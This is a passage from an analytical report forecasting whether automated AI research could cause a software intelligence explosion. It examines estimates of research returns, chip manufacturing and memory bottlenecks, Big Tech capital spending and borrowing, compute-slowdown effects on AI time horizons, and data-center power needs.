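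Eth and Davidson think the figures leave out two kinds of progress. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it software tools, multiply the gains from better training. Better software produces more capable researchers as well as more of them. Each might double $r$, and their best guess for $r$ is about 1 to 4.

They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing fast. With more chips, researchers could run more experiments. They could also work at new scales, for which nobody had yet designed algorithms, and may have found easy gains at each one. Laboratories with a fixed stock of chips would not have new scales to work at. The lower range includes values well below and well above 1, so it leaves the question open.

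### A forecast built on r

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, narrows this range to a single median in five steps, starting from the estimate for image recognition.

| Adjustment | $r$ after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
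| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy gains before full automation, around 2030 | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the first adjustment, where Davidson and Houlden doubled $r$ because small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 gives a final $r$ of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. In an appendix they check whether efficiency alone could sustain acceleration and put $r$ at 1 to 2, but they don't apply the last three adjustments there. Together, those would cut $r$ by 70%, to 0.3–0.6. The case for acceleration therefore relies on smarter AI researchers contributing much more than additional ones.

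Davidson and Houlden treat values of $r$ from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that $r$ starts above 1. They then simulate what happens after a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays fixed. This raises research labor 900-fold at once. They estimate from surveys of researchers and simple calculations that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

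One of those calculations shows why 900 times the labor speeds up progress so little. Labor and chips each get half the weight in research, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work, so the total speedup is about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

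They forecast about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. For the same progress in four months or less, the chances are about 40% and 10%. They measure progress at the recent overall pace, at which three years brings roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute. Because chips and software contributed about equally to that pace, software alone would need six years' worth of its recent gains to produce the same rise.

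These percentages are limited evidence about self-sustaining acceleration, because most of the compression could come from the initial jump in research labor. Suppose automation sped up software progress once and the new pace then stayed constant. Fitting three years of progress into one would require at least a sixfold speedup, which has a 60% chance given the range from 2 to 32. Fitting ten years into one would require at least a 20-fold speedup, which has a 17% chance. Both probabilities almost match the forecast.

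That jump depends on how well researchers' work can substitute for experiments. The simulation uses an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which imposes no cap on research effort. With a cap of 5.7, a sixfold speedup could not happen at the start, though the cap might rise later as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments. Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. They also note that holding compute constant is conservative, since laboratories would probably keep buying chips.

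### How far software can improve

Software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware, however favorable the returns are at first. For example, no algorithm will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading scientist. As software approaches the best possible on given hardware, $r$ must fall to zero, so the distance to that limit affects how long any acceleration lasts.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient human learning is than AI training. They put the computation that a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning at about $10^{24}$ operations, and assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes $10^{28}$ to train. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient. Allowing for errors in both numbers, they estimate that it is between 100 and 1 million times as efficient.

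Human learning also has flaws. The brain has far too little data for its size by the rule AI developers use to balance a model's size against its training data, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000 in possible improvement. People spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work, and they are often taught poorly. Brain cells communicate slowly and adjust their connections using only local information. Together, such factors give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude of possible improvement beyond human learning. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some factors may overlap. The total distance is then 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent overall pace.

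Nobody has observed improvements on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, which is just under three orders of magnitude. The brain learns far more efficiently than today's AI systems, so such efficiency is physically possible, but it may not be possible on AI chips, whose design differs from the brain's. The further orders of magnitude beyond the brain's efficiency are guesses.

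A distant limit wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls by an equal amount with every doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. In their median case, $r$ starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, so $r$ drops below 1 before software has improved by two orders of magnitude. The pace of progress would by then have risen by no more than about a third. Most of the speed in this case comes from full automation, and the feedback loop adds a modest and temporary gain. The assumption could be wrong, as returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or collapse early because further progress needs very large experiments.

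### More researchers and better researchers

Measuring research effort with a single number implies that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a chip delivers on tasks that AI can already do.

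An explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but progress is held up by the tasks people still do. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them and the supply of AI labor doesn't grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, comparable to $r$, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both exceed 1. The smaller return determines how fast progress accelerates.

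Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). On this estimate, doubling cumulative research would make AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tests, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Based on the lengths of the test tasks, Tadepalli also estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Together,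 these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability estimate is uncertain because the step from horizons to automated work relies on 15 test tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. Using all tasks longer than one hour instead lowers the estimated returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so AI may automate research more slowly than the horizons imply.

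Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. The median capability returns fell to 2.01, because the ranges for some inputs extend further below their central values than above them. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Capability alone was sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges reflect noisy data from past AI development.

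The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The central estimate of that rate averages four sources, with half the weight on a study of the prices of openly available models. That study found that the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 based on that study alone, but 0.1 based on another source that counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training.

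The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out compute for training and experiments, the two uses that skeptics worry about most, so a shortage of either cannot stop the simulated explosions. Tadepalli mentions a rough alternative that counts experimental compute as a research input alongside staff. By that measure, total research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8, so an explosion would need faster efficiency growth than the central estimate.

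Some of the model's omissions work in the opposite direction. In the model, AI that surpasses the best human researchers counts only as more efficient, which leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgment about which ideas to pursue. People also always do some share of the tasks, however small, so the model is unsuitable for research that AI has fully automated.

### The strength of the loop today

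Davidson and Houlden start their simulation after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate whether the partly automated loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. In this loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of these three links, and the loop sustains acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

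Two of the links in the loop come from existing data. In the period for which estimates exist, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1, meaning that efficiency grows about 1% for each 1% growth in research effort. The calculation measures capability with an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Across models, a 1% rise in training compute goes with a rise of 0.065 points on the index, and the calculation assumes that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, which means a full point has to raise it by about 15%.

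They found almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time found no clear productivity gain from AI in engineering. In a later survey, published with a different model (Claude Mythos Preview), Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which would give the loop a strength of 0.56, a little over half the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of nearly 12-fold over the same 16 points.

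Even 9% is probably too high for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research output rises by less than the staff's own speedup, because labor is only one input. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only 4% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect the figure to rise. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of the earliest models could do much useful research. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Past averages are therefore weak evidence about what the next model will add.

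Their estimate is also compatible with a later explosion. Once AI does all the research and research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, the links from efficiency to research effort have a combined strength of 1, and the condition for an explosion reduces to $r>1$. The estimates of $r$ are close to this threshold: 1.2 for Davidson and Houlden, 1.07 for Tadepalli's efficiency returns, and 1 for Cunningham and colleagues. They draw on overlapping data, so they are not independent.

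One experiment suggests that adding more copies of current AI systems has sharply diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The human contributors' work cost roughly \$2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents missed.

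AI may also improve only some parts of the software. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, accelerating for a while and then stalling until AI learns to improve the other parts. They suggest that AI will help most where it can check results easily, for example in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new model architectures.

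### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

All these estimates assume that better algorithms help on whatever chips a laboratory has. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining older language-model designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli's summary, their findings account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

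Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme toy case to show what this could mean for a fixed stock of chips. Normally, capability $C$ depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute $T$. In the toy case,

$$C=\min(A,T)\cdot T.$$

Suppose $T$ is 100. Raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, whereas the usual formula, $C=A\cdot T$, would give 100,000. A million automated researchers could keep producing better algorithms, but capability would stay at $T^2$ until the laboratory had more compute.

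This would be a ceiling, and its effect depends on how close today's software is to it. If $A$ is still far below $T$, a laboratory could make large gains before it needed more chips. Gundlach's results don't measure that distance. They show that past innovations helped more in larger runs, but they don't show whether better algorithms could still improve the largest runs now possible.

The reply, as with the need for large experiments, is that laboratories found such algorithms because they expected ever larger training runs. In support, Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers have no incentive to look for a design for superintelligence that they lack the chips to use, and could not test one if they found it, which is why nobody has one already. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would look for better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already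 do to some extent.

Some evidence supports the reply. Gundlach's work implies progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale, or about 17-fold over seven years. The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 is much larger, although it concerns a fixed and modest level of capability. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because training time also falls when software makes fuller use of a chip. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Software has clearly improved a great deal at fixed levels of capability, but the researchers who improved it could borrow ideas that others had developed with growing amounts of compute. Their success therefore doesn't show that progress would continue if the largest training runs stopped growing.

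If the reply is wrong, automated research would build up a stock of algorithms that laboratories could not use until they had more chips, the reverse of a compute overhang. New chips would then bring unusually large gains. In the toy case with $A$ at 1,000, raising compute $T$ tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, multiplies capability by 100. A software explosion that stalled for lack of chips could resume as quickly as factories delivered them.

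## How fast chips can be made and paid for

How soon factories could deliver the missing chips depends on how long a chip takes to pass through the supply chain and how long the industry takes to expand the chain's capacity. The time a chip spends in the chain delays deliveries but doesn't slow their growth. If every chip took a year from order to use and factories doubled their output each year, a laboratory's stock would still double each year, but a year later. Growth slows when some step in the chain can't expand as fast as the rest.

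### From order to working chip

A company such as Nvidia typically needs two to three years to design an AI chip, though overlapping teams let it release a new generation about once a year. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, then prints the design on silicon wafers, which takes three months or more. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and a buyer typically waits a year or longer for one.

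The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and their wafers also take months to process. A packaging plant then spends several weeks joining the processor and memory on a common base. Operators can install the finished chips within weeks if a building with enough electricity is ready.

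Chips of an existing design therefore take roughly six months to a year to go from order to working compute. Expanding production capacity takes longer. A packaging company can add a line in about a year, but a new factory for processors or memory takes two years or more.

Memory was the tightest bottleneck at the start of 2026. In October 2025, SK Hynix announced that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same storage, so its makers diverted wafers from memory for computers and phones, which also became scarce. New memory factories take years to build, so memory is also the most likely bottleneck in late 2026, although the companies don't publish the figures needed to compare it with other steps in the supply chain. Some of the delay now occurs at the end of that chain. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald,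 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by \$5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Output can still jump when a new design arrives. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the chips were about 20% more powerful on average. But one supplier's growth may use factory capacity that a competitor would otherwise have had, so growth in the world total is a better guide to the limit on chip production.

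### How fast the stock grows

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed recently, to 2.6-fold in the latest year. Epoch AI also found that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too, because older chips will become a negligible share of it.

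At 2.5-fold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years instead of just under six. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025. These chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, not counting servers and cooling.

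This measure counts only arithmetic operations, but running a trained model also depends on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data with one another. Epoch AI took these into account and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The number of automated researchers a laboratory can run could therefore grow much faster than its raw compute, while its capacity for large training runs grows more slowly.

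An individual laboratory's computing power can also grow faster than the world's total if the laboratory takes a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a laboratory started with a tenth of the world's compute and kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, it would have all of it in a little over five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

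### A 2024 forecast and the years since

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade under each of four limits. Electric power would allow about $2\times10^{29}$ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Chip manufacturing would allow about $9\times10^{29}$, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The central estimates for training data and latency were higher still. Latency limits a run because each step must finish before the next begins and signals take time to travel, so a run of fixed length can fit only so many steps, however many chips it uses.

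Epoch AI concluded that training runs of $2\times10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that whether anyone would pay for them was a separate question. Its estimates had wide ranges. The largest run that chip supply would allow was put at between $10^{29}$ and $5\times10^{30}$ operations, a factor of 50.

So far the industry has stayed on that path. Epoch AI's summary of data up to the end of 2025 lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. That is 25 times as many as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the growth rate was fourfold a year. A run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations would be 400 times larger than Grok 4's. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach that size in late 2029. They would reach it in early 2029 if they grew fivefold a year, which is Epoch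 AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020.

The supply of chips is also compatible with the forecast, which assumed that one training run could use about 100 million H100 equivalents. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 15 million, it will reach about 1.5 billion by the end of 2030, and such a run would use about 7% of it. But training runs have been growing faster than the stock, and the remaining years will require much more money than the past ones did.

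### The two hardware loops

So far, people have decided how many chips to make and have done most of the design work. Davidson and colleagues describe two feedback loops that could change this. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI systems, which design even better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate the factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them.

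Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, chip technology next and chip production last. Chip engineers often learn from experienced engineers rather than from documents, so AI systems have little to train on. Testing a new manufacturing process also takes physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots as well, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

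The chip technology loop is delayed by the time it takes to produce a substantial stock of new chips. This delay is probably shorter than the 12 months Davidson and colleagues inferred from Nvidia's revenue, because each dollar buys more computing power every year. At 2.6-fold growth a year, total computing power doubles in just under nine months. A company could equip a single training run sooner by giving it a larger share of the new chips. The chip production loop is slower because new factories take years to build.

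These delays limit the speed of a loop even if the design work takes no time. Suppose AI designs a chip instantly and the industry needs nine months to replace its stock. If each generation is twice as good as the last, compute per chip doubles every nine months. Each generation would have to be about 180 times better than the last for compute per chip to rise a thousandfold in a year. Faster thinking helps only if it produces larger improvements or shortens manufacturing time.

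The loops look strong in the long run. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, compared with one or two in most of the software estimates. Davidson and colleagues caution that thinking is only one of those inputs. If it had half the weight, doubling it alone would still yield two and a half doublings. It would yield less than one only if its weight were under a fifth. But, as in the objection about experimental compute, additional AI designers may achieve much less than the historical figure implies if physical tests and trial production can't keep up.

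Davidson and colleagues give the chip technology loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and the chip production loop 80%. For chip production, they reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output at least doubles when inputs do, unless raw materials become harder to extract. They put the chance at 90% with all the loops running together. These estimates leave out regulation and conflict, and they cover only the period after full automation, so they don't indicate how soon robots will be able to build a chip factory.

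They also estimate that better chip technology could raise effective compute about a millionfold before it reached physical limits. For the next several years, manufacturing delays therefore matter much more than those limits.

### How weak loops add up

A feedback loop too weak to accelerate growth by itself can still contribute to acceleration when combined with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

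A simplified version shows how the strengths combine. Let the amount of AI research labor, $L$, be proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the computing power of the average chip and by the number of chips. Write $g_L$ for the growth rate of $L$. If AI does all the research, software improves in the long run at $r_S\,g_L$ and chips improve at $r_H\,g_L$, where $r_S$ and $r_H$ are the returns to research in each field. Let the number of chips that the resulting income pays for grow at $m\,g_L$. The growth rate of $L$ is the sum of the three, so a given rate of growth sustains itself only if

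$$r_S+r_H+m=1.$$

Growth accelerates if the sum of the returns in software and hardware is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Returns of 0.6 in software and 0.5 in hardware would each be too low on their own to accelerate growth, but together they add up to 1.1.

AI doesn't have to do all the hardware research for the total returns to exceed the threshold. Suppose AI has a weight of only 5%, so a 1% increase in AI labor raises hardware research effort by 0.05%. Multiplying this weight by the historical hardware returns of 5 gives a hardware term of 0.25. Software returns of 0.8, the central estimate from computer chess, are below the threshold, but adding the hardware term brings the total to 1.05, which is above it. Income from AI would raise the total further.

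Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which a growth curve becomes infinite. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. It depends heavily on that condition, because the tasks AI can't yet do would hold up the rest.

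The same logic applies to today's partly automated loop. Cunningham and colleagues, whose models build on this work, roughly calculate that the software loop has a strength of 0.56 with compute held fixed. Better chips and additional income would have to supply the remaining 0.44 to reach 1. At returns of 5, AI would need a weight of about 9% in hardware research to supply this without extra income. This generously assumes that the historical returns apply to AI's contribution.

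The hardware term also takes effect late, because a better chip designed by AI can't be used for months. Until then, software has to keep improving on its own returns. A total just above 1 therefore implies acceleration over years, but it adds little to the case for an explosion within months, which still needs software returns above 1.

### How long the money can last

Buyers pay for chips out of income, and they now borrow to pay for some of them. Fitzgerald has tracked how much the four largest buyers planned to spend on data centers and other fixed assets in 2026, and the table gives those plans in billions of dollars.

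| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

In the third quarter the four spent over \$210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026), a report on the Turkish site Hisse.net, says they spent \$496.7 billion over the first nine months, almost all of the \$498 billion in cash that their businesses generated. A year earlier, the cash exceeded the spending by \$144.3 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent over \$66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

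The third quarter was worse. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about \$45 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли \$900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes a report in the Financial Times. Microsoft still had \$18.6 billion left over. The largest technology companies lost almost \$900 billion in market value after the quarterly results.

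Lenders are filling the gap for now. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued \$218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another \$400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Bank of America expects the largest data-center operators to spend up to \$1,163 billion in 2027, about \$163 billion more than they take in. Spending would then grow about 60%, compared with the 77% that the four companies had planned for 2026 after their first-quarter results. Some buyers plan faster growth, including SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers and plans to raise its investment from \$88.1 billion in 2026 to \$278 billion in 2027.

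World output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, is now roughly \$120 trillion, about 165 times the \$725 billion that the four companies plan to spend. The table shows how many years spending would take to reach various shares of world output. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing at the threefold rate, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Share of present world output | Threefold a year | 77% a year | 60% a year |
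|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 4.7 | 8.9 | 10.9 |

Ordinary economic growth would postpone these dates by a year or so at most. In practice, spending would reach its limit long before it took up all of world output, because people also need food and other essentials. Even 25% of world output is about what the world now invests in everything, from housing to railways. The starting figure is approximate because it includes some spending unrelated to AI and omits every buyer outside the four.

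Cunningham and colleagues, including the economist Basil Halperin, warn that the supply of capital or growth in the wider economy may limit future compute growth. Once AI spending reaches the largest share of GDP that people will accept, it can grow only as fast as GDP.

Compute would still grow after that, because each dollar buys more of it every year. In the latest figures, spending grew 1.84-fold in a year and the total computing power of new chips grew about 2.5-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much as a year before. This estimate treats the four companies as typical and assumes that chips were a constant share of their spending. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about 20 years instead of seven and a half.

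The economic loop could lift this limit. If AI raised world economic growth to 30% a year, spending could rise by 30% a year at a constant share of output, and compute could grow about 1.8-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would then take between 11 and 12 years. Money would stop being a constraint only if AI made the whole economy grow at rates that no large economy has sustained, and did so before lenders lost patience. Automated factories that built more factories could produce such growth, but the first ones would have to be built before it could start.

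### What slower growth would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute would affect AI capability, measured by METR's time horizon. In the model, the horizon $Y$ depends on effective training compute, and algorithms follow the law of motion from the previous section, with experimental compute in place of research effort. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out both human and automated researchers rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

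If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate $g$, algorithms eventually improve at $(\lambda/\beta)g$, and the horizon grows at

$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% with unchanged algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and cite a value of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. On these numbers, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if algorithms stand still, and by nearly 8 if compute for experiments also rises tenfold and better algorithms follow. When the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

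To check whether $\gamma$ is constant, they compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The horizon followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the top. This supports the part of the model about training compute, but doesn't test the assumption that only experimental compute drives progress in algorithms.

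The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, as reported in September 2025, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. If the past rate continued, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14, a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. Flattening returns lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed $\gamma$ to fall as compute grows, which their data weakly support, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

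If the model includes human researchers and hiring continues at its old pace, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without the researchers. Automated researchers would matter much more, since they can multiply far faster than a human staff can grow. The forecast is therefore close to a worst case for the effect of scarce chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say it applies only until a software intelligence explosion begins.

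The model fits recent data less well than the data it was built on. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the horizon doubles every seven months, as it had on average since 2019. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, even though growth in the world's compute has slowed. OpenAI's research compute may have grown faster than the world total, but other inputs, including AI's own contribution to research, could also have sped up progress.

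Under the model, if spending stopped growing and compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the horizon would grow at a little over a third of its former rate. Its doubling time would rise from seven months to about 19 months, or from 131 days to almost a year, depending on the starting estimate.

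## Electric power and permission to build

A company that has the money for chips and a supplier to make them still needs a site with enough electricity and the government's permission to build there. Lacking either can delay a project.

Engineers give a data center's size in watts because the power supply usually outlasts the chips. The operator can replace the chips every few years as long as the new ones stay within the load that the transformers, wiring and cooling can handle. Watts measure how fast a site uses energy, so a site that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity.

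### What a gigawatt can run

A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kilowatts. That is 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rack's other equipment, so one gigawatt can run about 555,000 chips. Each chip performs up to $2.5\times10^{15}$ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, about 2.5 times as many as an H100. The site would therefore equal about 1.4 million H100s.

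Chips never reach their top speed for long, because they have to wait for data. If they average 40% of it, a common assumption, a year of 31.5 million seconds gives

$$555{,}000\times 2.5\times10^{15}\times 3.15\times10^{7}\times 0.4\approx 1.7\times10^{28}$$

operations. That is about 35 times what Grok 4 took to train. The run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would occupy more than 11 gigawatts of these chips for a year, though later chips will need less power for the same work.

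This calculation covers only the computing hardware, whose demand Epoch AI calls IT power. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20% to that demand at the largest operators and 40% elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The operating site with the most IT power in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Anthropic and Amazon use. It had about 1,037 megawatts, compared with about 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

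Data centers of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025, equal to a constant 55 gigawatts, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, or 108 gigawatts, which would raise data centers' share of the world's electricity from 1.5% to about 3%. Data centers built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030.

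### Four ways to get power

The table compares the main options for supplying one gigawatt continuously. The gas and solar costs are rough calculations that assume round prices of \$2,000 per kilowatt for a gas plant, \$1 per watt for installed solar panels and \$200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries.

| Source | Time to first power | Rough cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Often several years | \$0.7 billion a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | Queue for studies and upgrades |
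| Gas turbines on site | Months if turbines are available | \$2.6–3.4 billion to build, plus fuel | Turbine shortage, air permits |
| Solar with batteries | One to two years after permits | About \$8.6 billion to build | Land, long cloudy spells |
| New nuclear reactors | About 15 years | About \$17 billion to build | Construction time |

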